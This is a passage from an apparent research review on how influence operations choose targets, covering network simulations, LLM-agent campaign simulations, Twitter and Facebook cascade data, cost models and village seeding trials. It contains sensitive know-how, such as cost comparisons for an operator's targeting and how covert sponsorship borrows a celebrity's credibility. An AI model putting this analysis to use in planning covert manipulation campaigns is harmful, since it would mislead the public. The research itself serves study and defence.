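The model does not include belief either. A user may have six false posts in their feed and believe none of them. For gain per attempt, the simulations cover the chance of a repost and the number of people reached, but not how far anyone's opinion moves. They also give hubs no special credibility, so users are as likely to repost a vaccine claim from a stranger as from a trusted doctor. Because the model has hubs but no opinion leaders, it cannot show what an operator would gain by winning over an opinion leader.

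A hub in this model only follows fake accounts and occasionally reposts their content. A paid commentator would deliberately share the message with every follower, and might do so every day for a month. The results are therefore little evidence about the effects of paying commentators or impersonating a trusted outlet.

The effect of targeting also depended on the level of infiltration. At 10 per cent infiltration in the 2024 version, each of about 500 fake accounts had roughly 1,000 followers among the 10,006 real users. With hub targeting, a user with five times the average number of followers would have followed about half of all the fake accounts. An operator who hopes to win over a few hubs is much closer to the runs with low infiltration, where targeting made little difference in either direction. Truong and colleagues call for more work on attackers with limited resources.

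Both versions also simplify how platforms choose what to show. The first puts the newest posts on top. The second also takes popularity into account, but does not personalise feeds or recommend posts from accounts a user doesn't follow. Recommendations could make targeting hubs more effective if a hub's repost makes a post popular enough for the platform to show it to strangers. They could also make hubs unnecessary if the platform recommends the fake account's post directly.

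The researchers compared some of the model's output with real data. In the first version, a small amount of infiltration was enough to make low-quality posts as popular as high-quality ones. Lou and colleagues had seen a similar pattern of popularity in data from Facebook and Twitter. The match supports the idea that fake accounts can help poor content spread, but it doesn't test whether hubs are better targets, because many patterns of following could produce the same popularity figures.

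### Committed accounts in opinion models

Other simulations measure opinions directly. For Tarantino, Mazza and colleagues (2026), in *Static and Dynamic Strategies for Influencing Opinions in Social Networks*, the main question was where to place "stubborn agents", who promote one view and never change their minds. Everyone else in the network of 1,000 people has an opinion between 0 and 1 and listens only to contacts whose opinions are close enough to their own. At each step, person i moves to a weighted average of those contacts' opinions:

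**new opinion of i = Σ(w × x) ÷ Σw, over contacts whose opinion x is within ε of i's own**

Here w is the strength of the tie and ε is how much disagreement the person tolerates, which varied from 0.05 to 0.25. Tarantino and colleagues turned between one and 20 people into stubborn agents, choosing them at random or by one of seven centrality measures. They ran each combination 50 times on each of 20 artificial networks.

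Central positions gave the stubborn agents more influence when they held the extreme opinion of 1 throughout. With very few agents, the final average opinion was about 0.65 under the best methods for choosing positions and about 0.55 under the weakest, which included random choice. With more agents, the gap shrank to about 0.05. The agents won over people who already leaned their way but barely changed the opinions of those on the other side.

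When the agents instead started at 0.5 and moved to 1 in stages, even one agent could bring at least 85 per cent of the population close to 1. With 20 agents, random placement did better than most of the central positions. Centrally placed agents drew so many people to 0.5 so quickly that those with more distant opinions no longer had anyone close enough to their own view to listen to.

One person is very unlikely to convert 85 per cent of a real population. People in this model are influenced only by their contacts, and they always move towards the opinion of anyone they listen to. Tarantino and colleagues did not check these rules against changes in real people's opinions. They also gave the operator full control of the chosen accounts without requiring any money or effort, whereas the Indiana researchers only gave fake accounts some popular followers. The finding that central positions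 help therefore applies best to an operator who already controls a hub, and even then it depends on what the hub says.

### Language-model agents

In the newest simulations, language models play the users. Each agent has a persona, reads posts and writes its own, so researchers can study the wording of messages as well as their number. Researchers have mostly studied how influence operations organise themselves or what kind of campaign they run, and less often whom they target.

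*Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents* (Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation in which ten agents, the campaign's operators, promoted a political candidate and a hashtag to 40 ordinary users. When the operators knew only their goal, each of their posts received an average of 0.75 reposts from ordinary users. This rose to 1.02 when they knew who their teammates were, and to 1.19 when they also met regularly to agree on a strategy. The mix of users who responded did not become more diverse. In their meetings, some operators suggested reposting and replying to accounts that were already getting a lot of engagement. This is close to hub targeting, and they came up with it without human guidance, but Orlando and colleagues did not test whether it worked better than the alternatives. The researchers also point out that using a hashtag does not mean agreeing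 with it.

*Execution and assessment of agentic influence operations in simulated social networks* (Buitrago López, Montoro Aguilera and colleagues, 2026) found that replying to busy conversations worked well. It compared three kinds of campaign in a network of 1,000 accounts, varying the share of hostile accounts from zero to 45 per cent. A campaign that introduced a new story needed about 30 per cent of all accounts to reach more than 80 per cent of ordinary users. One that replied to an existing story with a competing version reached over 90 per cent in four runs out of five with only 4 per cent of accounts, and also reversed a trend towards believing the original story. A third campaign amplified a story that was already popular. It reached most users, but their beliefs changed little more than they did without the campaign.

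This resembles posting under a hub's messages, because the replies use attention that somebody else has attracted. But the hostile accounts chose posts by their content, not by the popularity of the people who wrote them. Each campaign also dealt with a different topic, so people may have been easier to persuade about the war in Ukraine than about immigration, whatever the method.

Olejnik, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *IO Factory*, simulated a much larger audience of 10,000 civilians and 1,000 operators. A language model judged how persuasive each post was, and a fixed formula then changed the reader's attitude:

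**change = persuasiveness × trust in the source × reader's susceptibility × repetition × update rate × direction × judge's confidence**

In the simulation by Olejnik and colleagues, a post has less effect each time a reader sees it again. Unlike the Indiana model, the simulation also accounts for trust in the source. If a reader trusts one account twice as much as another, the same post from that account has twice the effect. A simulation of this kind could compare a trusted neighbour with a distant celebrity, but Olejnik and colleagues compared runs that had operators with matching runs that had none. Over 13 such pairs, the campaign raised both trust in Russia and support for eating insects by about 0.13 on a scale from 0 to 10, and in a separate design it lowered trust in public institutions by 0.34. The researchers state that these figures do not estimate real-world persuasion.

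In *Opinion Polarization in LLM-Based Social Networks*, Safarpoor Dehkordi, Shirzadi and Zehmakan (2026) varied where manipulators sat in a simulated network. They chose manipulators at random, by number of outgoing links, by how many shortest paths ran through them, or by a method that spread them across large, moderate communities. The manipulators posted extreme versions of views they already leaned towards. Even a small number of strategically placed manipulators noticeably increased polarisation, measured as the variance of everyone's opinions. But becoming manipulators also made these users more active and more stubborn, so a comparison with an undisturbed network cannot show how much their position contributed. Polarisation is also a different aim from persuasion, because pushing both sides outwards equally raises the variance without changing the average opinion.

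| Simulation | What the researchers measured | Did they vary the operators' position? | Basis for the simulated people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orlando and colleagues | Coordination, hashtag use, size of cascades | No | Profiles drawn from real Twitter users |
| Buitrago López and colleagues | Share of users reached, change in belief | No | Representative demographics; closer calibration against real data left for later |
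| Olejnik and colleagues | Change in attitude compared with a run without operators | No | Generated personas; calibration left for later |
| Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues | Polarisation and extremity of opinions | Yes, in four ways | Assigned personas with different levels of activity and stubbornness |

An agent with the age, job and politics of a real Twitter user may still react differently from that user, for example by being more attentive or more polite to strangers. Buitrago López and colleagues had a language model state what each agent believed after reading its feed, and Olejnik and colleagues used the same model both to write posts and to judge how persuasive they were. If language models overrate the kind of arguments they write, these simulated audiences are too easy to persuade, and comparing simulated runs would not reveal it.

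## Twitter reposting chains and the cost of influential accounts

Records of what real people reposted don't depend on rules chosen by a simulation's designers. Twitter's records from 2009 were unusually complete, because researchers could collect both the public posts and the lists of who followed whom. *Everyone's an Influencer* (Bakshy, Hofman and colleagues, 2011) used these records to test whether a marketer could predict whose posts would spread. Duncan Watts, a co-author, had earlier run simulations in which well-connected people had only a small advantage.

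### Predicting who would start a large cascade

The researchers recorded 1.03 billion public posts over two months and tracked links shortened with bit.ly, which work like tags and make each repost easy to find. A user counted as a seed if they posted a link that nobody they followed had already posted. The study covered 1.6 million seeds, who started 74 million cascades.

If Ben followed Ana and posted the same link after she did, the researchers assumed Ana had influenced Ben. When Ben followed several earlier posters, they tried crediting the first, crediting the most recent, and splitting the credit equally, and reached the same conclusions with all three rules. The method overstates influence when people with similar interests find the same link independently. It also misses everyone who read the link without reposting it.

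Almost no links spread beyond the seed, the user who first posted them. The average cascade contained 1.14 users including the seed, and the median cascade contained only the seed. A few links drew thousands of reposts, but even the longest chains were only nine steps long.

Bakshy and colleagues used the first month's data to predict the second month's cascades. Their model grouped users by follower count, posting activity, joining date and several measures of past success. The only useful predictors were a user's follower count and how often direct followers had reposted the user's links. The model predicted the largest cascades, about 8.7 further posts per link, for users with more than about 1,870 followers and at least 6.2 reposts per link from direct followers.

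The predictions explained 98 per cent of the variation in influence for whole groups, but only 34 per cent for individual users. Large cascades almost always started with users who had many followers and a good record, but they were so rare that most such users never started one. The researchers advised marketers to target many people and rely on the average.

Paid raters judged a sample of the linked pages. The more interesting and cheerful pages spread further on average, but adding the ratings to the predictive model did not improve its predictions. A language model that writes more interesting posts might therefore increase how far an operation's posts spread on average without making the success of any one post much more predictable.

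### Short chains and large broadcasts

Sharing chains are short elsewhere online too. *The Structure of Online Diffusion Networks* (Goel, Watts and Goldstein, 2012) compared seven kinds of online sharing, including Twitter news links, an online game and a paid internet phone service. In every case, at least 73 per cent of cascades never spread beyond the person who started them (the seed), and only 1 to 6 per cent of all adoptions happened more than one step from a seed. The rare large cascades were too small to change the average much, whereas most introductions of bird flu into humans die out quickly but one pandemic can cause more infections than all the others combined. An operator's message will therefore usually get most of its audience from the followers of whoever repeats it.

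Finding enough large cascades to study required far more data. Goel, Anderson and colleagues (2016), in *The Structural Virality of Online Diffusion*, traced about a billion cascades of news stories, videos, images and petitions on Twitter. About one in 4,000 reached 100 people, which left 219,855 to examine. The researchers wanted to know whether these had grown through a broadcast, in which many people repost from one source, or through a long chain of people who each influenced a few others. They measured this as

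**structural virality = average number of steps between two people in the cascade**

If 100 people repost directly from one source, almost every pair is two steps apart, and the score is 1.98. If the same 101 people form a single line, each reposting from the person before, the score is 34.

Even among images and videos with 10,000 reposts or more, the median score was below 3. Petitions scored between 7 and 8, possibly because few accounts with huge followings post them. Large cascades came in every mixture of the two patterns, and their size was only weakly related to how chain-like they were. Goel and colleagues concluded that popularity depends largely on the size of the biggest single broadcast.

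This favours hubs much more than the Watts–Dodds simulations did, because those left out accounts with mass audiences. By 2012 the most popular Twitter users had tens of millions of followers. Goel and colleagues also simulated a message so weak that each person would pass it on to only 0.5 others on average. Such a message would normally fade out, but in a network with very large hubs it occasionally reached one and spread widely. The simulation produced large cascades about as often as Twitter did, though not in the same variety of shapes.

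A hub can also spread someone else's message by reposting it. *Prestige bias drives the viral spread of content reposted by influencers* (2024) examines posts with more than 5,000 reposts and links early reposts by highly influential users to longer chains. But because the sample includes only successful posts, we can't tell from it how often a hub's repost leads to no further spread. Bakshy and colleagues included messages that failed to spread, and found that most did fail.

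The chains themselves are also uncertain, because Twitter's data credited every repost to the original poster, even if the reposter had seen the post through someone else. DeVerna, Pierri and colleagues (2024), in *How the cascade inference problem distorts information diffusion*, reassigned the credit, assuming that people were more likely to have reposted from popular accounts or recent reposters. The new ranking of influential Twitter users correlated with the original at only 0.19 to 0.33. The raw data had given original posters some of the credit due to the people who passed their posts on.

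The earlier Twitter studies reconstructed their chains from follower lists, so they avoided the crudest version of this error. But follower lists don't show when someone found a post through a search. DeVerna and colleagues also found that for cascades of about 100 people or more, different reconstruction methods agreed on less than a fifth of the links. Mistakes about who passed a post to whom affect the shape of a cascade more than its size, so the finding that most cascades are tiny is more reliable than the finding that broadcasts dominate the large ones.

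### Facebook and recommended posts

Facebook's records remove some of this guesswork because they show which share button each person clicked and how many people saw each post. In *The Diffusion and Reach of (Mis)Information on Facebook*, González-Bailón, Lazer and colleagues (2024) worked with Meta, the platform's owner, to study about a billion posts that American adults shared around the 2020 election. Long chains were again uncommon. Only 1.2 per cent of the posts got 100 or more shares, but these received over half of all views.

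Facebook separates hubs from ordinary users more clearly than Twitter does. Celebrities, politicians and brands can run Pages with unlimited followers, while a personal account can have at most 5,000 friends. Among posts with at least 100 shares, 24.4 per cent of those from Pages reached 100,000 views, compared with 8.2 per cent of those from personal accounts. About the same proportion of each reached a million views, 1.8 per cent for Pages and 1.9 per cent for personal accounts.

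Misinformation spread differently. Personal accounts started 89 per cent of the roughly 114,000 widely shared posts that fact-checkers rated false. These posts spread slowly, through long, narrow chains of users. González-Bailón and colleagues think the most likely reason is that Facebook reduced the visibility of Pages and Groups that repeatedly shared falsehoods but did not penalise individual users in the same way until 2021. This moderation gave Pages a reason not to post falsehoods, but the false posts they did start were more likely to reach a large audience. Of these, 10.6 per cent reached 100,000 views, compared with 2.7 per cent of those from personal accounts.

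In 2020 Facebook's feed showed people only adverts and posts from accounts or groups they had chosen. Bluesky, a newer platform similar to Twitter, still works in a fairly similar way. According to *Out-of-Network Attention Dynamics on Bluesky* (2026), 80.6 per cent of users' interactions were with people they followed or people those people followed. On TikTok, by contrast, most views come from a feed of recommendations, so an account's follower count is only loosely related to its reach, according to *Auditing Differential Visibility of Political Content on TikTok* (2026).

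Tian, Dew and Iyengar (2023), in *Mega or Micro?*, compare a TikTok account with 8.6 million followers that got 455,000 views with one with 1.5 million followers that got 850,000. They propose measuring the percentage by which views rise when followers rise by 1 per cent. If views rose by half a per cent, an account with four times as many followers would get only twice as many views, and an operator who paid by the follower would overpay for hubs.

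### What the same money buys

Bakshy and colleagues had worked through a similar question for Twitter. They imagined a marketer who pays people to post, at a cost per person of

**cost = cost of finding and recruiting the person + number of followers × price per follower**

The study assumed that a paid tweet costs one cent per follower, based on news reports, and varied the cost of recruiting each person. If recruiting was free, the least influential group, whose members had an average of 14 followers, generated the most influence per dollar, more than 15 times as much as the most influential group. At $100 per recruit, the most cost-effective users were still fairly ordinary. Hubs became the most cost-effective only when recruiting each person cost about $1,000.

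The fixed recruitment cost matters because the marketer pays it for every recruit. Without it, a user with 14 followers costs 14 cents and one with a million costs $10,000, about 71,000 times as much. With a recruitment cost of $1,000, the second user costs only 11 times as much. Software that finds and contacts people cheaply lowers the recruitment cost, which in this model shifts the advantage towards ordinary users.

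The model is based on posts that users chose to share themselves. Bakshy and colleagues warned that material from marketers might spread differently, and they wanted experiments to test their conclusions. Later sales data are consistent with those conclusions. In *Revenue Generation Through Influencer Marketing*, Beichert, Bayerl and colleagues (2024) analysed nearly 1.9 million purchases and ran three field studies with hundreds of paid endorsements. Influencers with large followings brought in six times as much revenue as those with very small ones but cost 18 times as much, so each dollar spent on them earned a third as much. The researchers attribute this largely to weaker engagement between popular influencers and their followers.

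MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Surprising ROI of Small Online Influencers* reports that 7 per cent of likes, comments and shares on the smallest influencers' posts led to a sale, compared with 3 per cent for large influencers. It also describes a second study in which large influencers' greater reach may make up for the difference. Buying a product is a stronger response than reposting a link, but it is not a change of political opinion. The figures also cover only paid influencers, so they provide little evidence of what it costs to persuade someone to repeat a message without pay.

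### A worked comparison

The following invented numbers illustrate how cost and scarcity interact in an operation that relies on persuasion. The comparison uses the gain per attempt, but assumes that every follower sees the message and that each viewer's opinion moves by the same amount, whoever passes it on.

| | Hub | Ordinary account |
|---|---|---|
| Followers | 500,000 | 200 |
| Chance of passing the message on | 1 in 2,000 | 1 in 20 |
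| Expected viewers per attempt | 250 | 10 |
| Expected viewers per dollar if every attempt costs $1 | 250 | 10 |
| Expected viewers per dollar if a hub attempt costs $50 | 5 | 10 |
| Attempts needed for 125,000 expected viewers | 500 | 12,500 |

If an attempt to persuade a hub costs the same as an attempt on an ordinary account, targeting hubs is 25 times as effective for the same spending. The two are equally effective when a hub attempt costs 25 times as much, and targeting ordinary accounts is twice as effective when a hub attempt costs 50 times as much.

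Relying on hubs is much riskier than relying on ordinary accounts, which the averages don't show. Suppose there are only 500 suitable hubs and the operator tries each once. The expected audience is 125,000, but if the hubs decide independently, there is a 78 per cent chance that none passes the message on and nobody sees it. If one does, the audience is at least 500,000. With 12,500 ordinary accounts, about 625 would pass the message on, and the audience would nearly always be between 115,000 and 135,000. An operator who needs one big success might still prefer the hubs.

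Automation lowers the cost of attempts on both hubs and ordinary accounts. If both became 100 times cheaper, targeting ordinary accounts would still be twice as effective per dollar, but a $25,000 budget would cover 50,000 attempts on hubs when only 500 hubs exist. One attempt on every hub would cost $250, leaving enough for nearly 2.5 million attempts on ordinary accounts.

Automation may also lower the cost of attempts on hubs more than the cost of attempts on ordinary accounts. If hubs were expensive mainly because staff had to research each person, software might reduce the cost of an attempt from 50 times that of an ordinary account to 10 times. Hubs would then return 2.5 times as much for the same money, and a sensible operator would try them first. But with only 500 hubs, any further growth would have to come from ordinary accounts or from trying the same hubs again.

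Repeated attempts are likely to work less well. A journalist may read one odd message but will probably grow suspicious after receiving forty in a week, especially if several operations try the same thing. If the chance of success fell from one in 2,000 to one in 20,000, a full round of hubs would yield only 12,500 expected viewers, the same number as 1,250 ordinary attempts. Paying a commentator avoids this problem, but software does not lower the fee.

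The numbers for ordinary accounts may also be too optimistic. In Bakshy's data, the average link got only 0.14 reposts in total from everyone who could see it, so one person in 20 is a high rate for a message from a stranger. Friends also share many of the same followers, so thousands of attempts would reach some people repeatedly.

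## Field experiments that chose who heard a message first

Records of who reposted what can't fully show whether hubs spread stories or pick ones that would have spread anyway. Village studies can have a similar problem. *Evaluating stochastic seeding strategies in networks (2018)* discusses research in which villages adopted more of an innovation when the contacts of the seeds, the people who heard about it first, also knew one another. But the seeds weren't chosen at random, and close-knit villages might have adopted more no matter who heard first. In a randomised trial, researchers randomly assign each village a method of choosing seeds, so a consistent difference in how far the message travels must come from the choice of seeds.

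### Villagers who know who spreads news

The economists Banerjee, Chandrasekhar and colleagues (2014), in *Using Gossips to Spread Information*, looked for a way to choose well-placed first recipients without mapping a network. In 33 Indian villages whose networks they had already mapped, they asked every adult who would be the best person to start spreading a piece of information. The people villagers named consistently ranked in the top quarter for what the researchers call diffusion centrality, and many were in the top tenth.

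Diffusion centrality is the expected number of times that people would hear a piece of news that started with a given person. If everyone who has heard the news tells each contact with probability q in each round, then after T rounds

**diffusion centrality = (qg + (qg)² + … + (qg)^T) · 1**

Here g is a matrix recording who is linked to whom, and multiplying by 1, a column of ones, adds up the hearings across the village. Suppose q is 0.5 and there are two rounds. A person with ten contacts who know nobody else scores 7.5, while a person with five contacts who each have ten links scores 15. The score therefore depends on how well connected a person's contacts are, as well as how many there are.

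Villagers can work out who is most central without knowing this mathematics. Banerjee and colleagues proved that if people count how often each person is named as the source of gossip, the resulting rankings eventually match the true order of centrality.

The trial took place in 213 other villages in the state of Karnataka. In each, the researchers told three or five households that anyone who made a free call to a certain number would win cash or a mobile phone. They picked these households at random in 71 villages, from respected elders in another 71, and from people the villagers had nominated in the remaining 71. Villages with randomly picked households produced an average of 8.1 calls, compared with 6.9 in those with elders and 11.7 in those with nominees.

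The gap between nominees and random seeds is large, but it could easily be due to chance (p = 0.19). Some of the random seeds happened to be nominees too, so the researchers made a second comparison. Villages with neither a nominee nor an elder among the seeds produced 5.8 calls, and villages with at least one nominee produced 3.8 more, an increase of 65 per cent (p = 0.04). This result is more precise, but it relies on adjusting statistically for the number of nominees in each village.

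The nominees' network position explains part of their success, but perhaps not all of it. When Banerjee and colleagues controlled for diffusion centrality, the estimated advantage of nominees fell only slightly, although the estimates were imprecise. Villagers may also have considered who was talkative or whom others listened to when choosing nominees. In one village, which the researchers left out of the main analysis, a nominee with low diffusion centrality put up posters, and the village produced 106 calls, compared with three in the median village.

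The elders' poor results are weak evidence against the influence of opinion leaders, because Banerjee and colleagues deliberately chose a message that people could act on without trusting whoever told them. Trust in an elder might matter much more if the message were that the local well was unsafe.

### Friends of randomly chosen people

A simpler method is to pick people at random, ask each to name a friend, and use the friends as seeds. This works because of the friendship paradox: on average, people's friends have more friends than they do. Suppose nine people each have one friend, the same tenth person. The ten people have an average of 1.8 friends. But if a researcher picks one of the ten at random and asks them to name a friend, nine times out of ten they will name the tenth person, who has nine friends. The person named therefore has 8.2 friends on average.

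Kim and colleagues tested this method in 2015 in 32 Honduran villages with 5,773 participants. They seeded two health products, chlorine for purifying water and multivitamins, and counted the tickets that villagers exchanged for them. The seeds were named friends in some villages, random people in others, and in the rest the 5 per cent of villagers named most often as a friend or relative. Villagers redeemed around 55 per cent of the chlorine tickets under all three methods. For multivitamins, they redeemed between 61 and 74.3 per cent, with the highest rate where named friends were the seeds. Seeding the best-connected people was not significantly better than random seeding for either product. Kim and colleagues suspected that the best-connected people knew one another and so kept reaching the same people.

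Hsiao and Christakis reanalysed the data and found that seeding hubs worked less well for chlorine in villages where a few people had most of the ties. For multivitamins, it worked slightly better in such villages, though mostly because of one of them. They attribute the difference to chlorine needing more reinforcement from other people, which fits their simulations. But they inferred that need from chlorine's lower uptake, which could have had other causes, such as its taste. The comparison also covers only nine hub-seeded villages for each product, and the experiment did not randomise how ties were distributed within villages.

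*Induction of social contagion for diverse outcomes in structured experiments* (Airoldi and Christakis, 2024) reports a much larger trial, which compared named friends with random seeds among 24,702 people in 176 Honduran villages. Health workers visited the chosen households every month for 22 months to teach them about caring for mothers and babies. The researchers varied the share of households visited across villages, from none to all, then surveyed everyone, including people in unvisited households, on 117 measures of knowledge, attitudes and behaviour.

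The researchers compared the two methods by the share of households health workers would have to visit to match the results of visiting them all. For the belief that fathers should accompany mothers to prenatal care, that share was 39 per cent with random seeds and 32 per cent with named friends. Named friends were measurably more efficient on 34 of the 117 measures, and the saving on those 34 averaged 7.4 percentage points. For households that received no visits, the saving averaged only 1.5 points across nearly all the measures, though it was larger where health workers visited few households.

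Skipping seven households in every hundred is valuable if each one requires 22 visits, but much less so to an operator whose software can send another hundred messages for almost nothing.

Information also travelled further than it usually does on Twitter. Of the 44 measures of behaviour, 10 showed a significant effect from people at least two steps away. Knowledge generally spread more easily than behaviour. But the seeds had spent nearly two years learning from a visitor they knew, a far stronger intervention than a single post.

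### Why a few extra random seeds can be enough

A campaign can use more seeds instead of finding better ones. *Just a Few Seeds More* (Akbarpour, Malladi and Saberi, 2025) proved that, under the independent cascade model, a few extra random seeds can outperform the best possible set in a broad range of random networks. The exception is when even the best set doesn't spread the message far. The Stanford business school article *Are Influencers Overrated?* gives an example in which seven random seeds reach roughly as many people as five optimal ones.

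To see why, imagine again that only the links that would carry the message remain. If the message spreads easily, these links join many people into one large group, and a seed anywhere in that group reaches all of it. If the group contains 40 per cent of the population, one random seed has a 40 per cent chance of landing in it, but with seven random seeds there is a 97 per cent chance that at least one does. Choosing seeds carefully then adds little. If the message spreads poorly, the remaining links form only small groups, and even the best seeds reach only the largest of them.

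When a message spreads poorly, as most do on Twitter, careful targeting may still multiply its audience many times. A commentator with a million followers reaches a small share of a country of 300 million, but an operator might be very pleased with that audience.

Random seeding is also much less effective when people need to hear from more than one source. Beaman, BenYishay and colleagues (2021), in *Can Network Theory-Based Targeting Increase Technology Adoption?*, ran a trial in 200 Malawian villages to find out which farmers should learn about a new farming technology first. In some villages, they chose these seed farmers using network data and models of how the technology might spread. In others, a government adviser chose them, or the researchers used the distance between homes as a rough guide to who knew whom.

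Beaman and colleagues found that targeting based on network theory could do better than the usual approach of relying on the adviser. The pattern of adoption was consistent with most farmers needing to learn from several people before trying the technology. Without suitable targeting, adoption could stall and stay low indefinitely. The researchers also identified cheaper ways to get some of the benefit of network data.

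Suppose a village has 200 farmers with ten contacts each, and a farmer adopts only after hearing from two seeds. With two random seeds, on average fewer than one farmer knows both. Choosing two seeds who share six contacts would give six farmers the reinforcement they need. With ten random seeds, about 16 farmers would know at least two. Where seeds are cheap, a campaign can partly make up for poor placement by adding more, but it needs many more.

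Simulations in *Behavioral Communities and the Atomic Structure of Networks* (2017) had similar results. When people acted only after several of their contacts had, random seeding achieved about 50 per cent of the best possible spread. A method that placed seeds in groups of people who tend to behave alike achieved about 80 per cent. When that threshold was very high, seeding only a few people worked badly, however carefully they were chosen.

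### What a celebrity adds besides followers

In the village trials, a well-placed seed could succeed by reaching more people or by being more convincing. *Do Celebrity Endorsements Matter?* (Alatas, Chandrasekhar and colleagues, 2023) separated these two effects. In 2015 and 2016, the researchers worked with an Indonesian government envoy to promote vaccination on Twitter. They recruited 37 celebrities and nine organisations with over 11 million followers between them, as well as 1,032 ordinary users, mostly students. Participants let an app post from their accounts, using messages drawn at random from 550 that the Ministry of Health had approved.

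Sometimes the celebrity's account posted the message directly, and sometimes it retweeted the message from an ordinary user's account. At the time, Twitter showed readers only a tweet's original author and the person who had passed it to them. So if a follower of the celebrity retweeted the message, that follower's own followers learned of the celebrity's involvement only if the celebrity's account had posted the original tweet.

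| | What the celebrity's followers saw | What the followers' followers saw |
|---|---|---|
| The celebrity's account posted the message | The celebrity as author | The celebrity as author, passed on by someone they follow |
| An ordinary account posted it and the celebrity retweeted it | An ordinary author, passed on by the celebrity | An ordinary author, passed on by someone they follow, with no sign of the celebrity |

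The followers' followers liked and retweeted messages 72 per cent more often when the celebrity's name was visible. These readers were always the same distance from the celebrity and the messages came from the same list, so the increase reflects endorsement rather than reach. However, people who retweet a celebrity may have different followers from people who retweet a student. To check whether this explained the increase, the researchers instructed some of their recruits to retweet messages. The estimated effect was at least as large, but the sample was smaller and the result could be due to chance (p = 0.12).

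Direct followers gave three times as many likes and retweets to messages that appeared to be the celebrity's own as to messages the celebrity had only passed on, even though they knew the celebrity was involved in both cases. The celebrities had not written or edited any of the messages. An operation that gets a hub to repost its material may therefore gain much less than one that gets the hub to present the same material as the hub's own.

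Alatas and colleagues attribute 43 per cent of the response to authorship, 24 per cent to endorsement and the remaining third to the message itself. The split is approximate because it combines results from two different audiences, and because direct followers could see the celebrity's endorsement in both versions.

Both effects are small compared with the difference in reach. The average celebrity had about 263,000 followers, more than 500 times the average ordinary recruit's 511. Celebrities' followers may pay less attention to each post, but a threefold increase from authorship would still explain only a small part of a hub's advantage.

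Two other results bear on how influence operations try to make messages look credible. Adding up to 15 retweets from recruited accounts didn't change how many other people retweeted a message, but 15 is a modest number for a celebrity's post, so larger efforts to inflate popularity might still work. Citing a medical source reduced retweets by 27 per cent. The researchers suggest that people share a claim partly to show that they can recognise good information, and that a visible source gives them less opportunity to do so. If this holds for other topics, an operation with no credible source to cite is at little disadvantage in getting its claims shared.

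Likes and retweets greatly overstated the effect on what people knew. The researchers surveyed 2,441 Twitter users by phone after randomly choosing which celebrities would post before the survey and which after. Seeing about 15 more of the campaign's tweets raised the share of people who recognised its hashtag from roughly 8 per cent to 9 per cent. The share who knew that vaccines were made in Indonesia rose from about 58 per cent to 60 per cent, although the evidence for that increase was weak. Where the vaccines were made mattered because of a rumour that they contained pig products, which would make them unacceptable to Muslims. The researchers found no improvement in three other areas of knowledge. People reported more vaccinations among their friends and neighbours, but there was no clear change in whether they had vaccinated their own children.

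### Following creators during an election

The Indonesian survey measured the effect of a few tweets over about a month. In *How social media creators shape mass politics*, Chmel, Kim and colleagues (2025) tested months of exposure to creators before and after the 2024 US presidential election. They recruited 4,716 Americans aged 18 to 45 who regularly used Instagram, TikTok or YouTube. From August to December, they encouraged some participants to follow five creators who were new to them.

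One group received recommendations for progressive creators who mostly covered politics. A second group received recommendations for creators who mostly made videos about subjects such as food, fashion or celebrities but sometimes discussed policy from a progressive viewpoint. A programme called the Better Internet Initiative had paid these mostly apolitical creators to make about ten fact-checked policy videos each, in their own style. A third group followed creators who avoided politics. For comparison, some participants received no recommendations, and others received short policy messages by text and email. The Initiative's managers helped design the study but had no access to its data.

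Recommendations alone had only a modest effect on what people watched. The main results come from participants who could also earn $20 in each of nine quizzes about their creators' videos. They watched about 11 to 15 more videos per creator than people in the control group did.

Following either kind of progressive creator moved participants' policy views to the left. Around the election, the gap between them and the group following non-political creators was about 0.1 standard deviations, which would be 2.5 points on a 100-point scale with a standard deviation of 25. Part of the gap came from the non-political group becoming more conservative, possibly because the quizzes led them to spend more time on social media when right-leaning content was popular. But when participants were later offered a choice of causes to support, those who had followed progressive creators favoured liberal causes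 over conservative ones by about 10 percentage points more than either the non-political group or people who had received no recommendations.

Participants who followed the political creators were also several percentage points more likely to report voting for Kamala Harris. The study found no effect on turnout, protest or other political activity.

The mostly apolitical creators influenced policy views about as much as the political creators did, although they published an average of about 23 political videos each during the study, compared with about 148 for each political creator. Participants rated the apolitical creators as more informative and trustworthy, and Chmel and colleagues conclude that trust made each of their political videos more effective. The two kinds of creator also differed in style and partisanship, so the experiment can't show that posting less about politics would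 make a political creator more persuasive. It does suggest that a hub can be an opinion leader outside its own subject, since people who had come for recipes or jokes were still influenced by the creator's views on health care.

Text and email messages generally had smaller effects than the creators' videos. This is some evidence that the messenger matters, but participants who got the messages received only five bullet points every two weeks, while the others watched dozens of videos.

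The study measured persuasion among people whose attention the researchers had paid for. It did not test how many viewers a creator would attract or whether those viewers would persuade anyone else. It therefore helps estimate one part of the gain per attempt, the average change in opinion among regular viewers, but provides little information about reach. Chmel and colleagues think that people who choose to follow a creator may feel a stronger connection and be easier to influence than the study's participants were.

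### Willing seeds and useful messages

The seeds in these trials had good reasons to cooperate. Villagers were passing on news of a free prize or learning how to care for a baby. The Indonesian celebrities had agreed to help a public health campaign backed by their government, and the Better Internet Initiative paid its creators. The experiments therefore measured how effective seeds are once they agree to help, but a hostile operator must first get that agreement or find a way around it.

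Whether seeds will cooperate matters most where good seeds have only a small advantage. In Karnataka, nominees produced 11.7 calls and random villagers 8.1. If seeds who refuse to help produce no calls, the nominees' advantage disappears once they are about 31 per cent less likely than random villagers to cooperate. A celebrity with 500 times as many followers could be far harder to recruit and still be the better target, at least if both attempts cost the same.

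Nomination also relies on people giving a stranger honest answers about their neighbours. Banerjee and colleagues studied communities of around a thousand people and doubted that the method would work fully in networks of hundreds of thousands or millions. An operator in another country would have to guess whom people trust or infer it from public posts.

The messages in these experiments met little opposition. Nobody lost anything if a neighbour also entered the phone draw, and no rival campaign told Honduran mothers to ignore the health workers. A false accusation against a politician would probably attract denials, and some of the people who heard it would know it was false. People may also need confirmation from several sources before they believe such a claim, which makes the Malawi trial a better guide than the phone promotion.

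The findings about how audiences respond to a familiar name are more likely to carry over. Indonesian Twitter users responded to messages as if the celebrities had written them, although the words came from a ministry-approved list. A covert sponsor who supplied a script could get the same benefit while the arrangement stayed secret. None of these experiments tested how much trust audiences would keep after learning of a hidden sponsor.

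## State-backed accounts removed by Twitter: where they sat in the network

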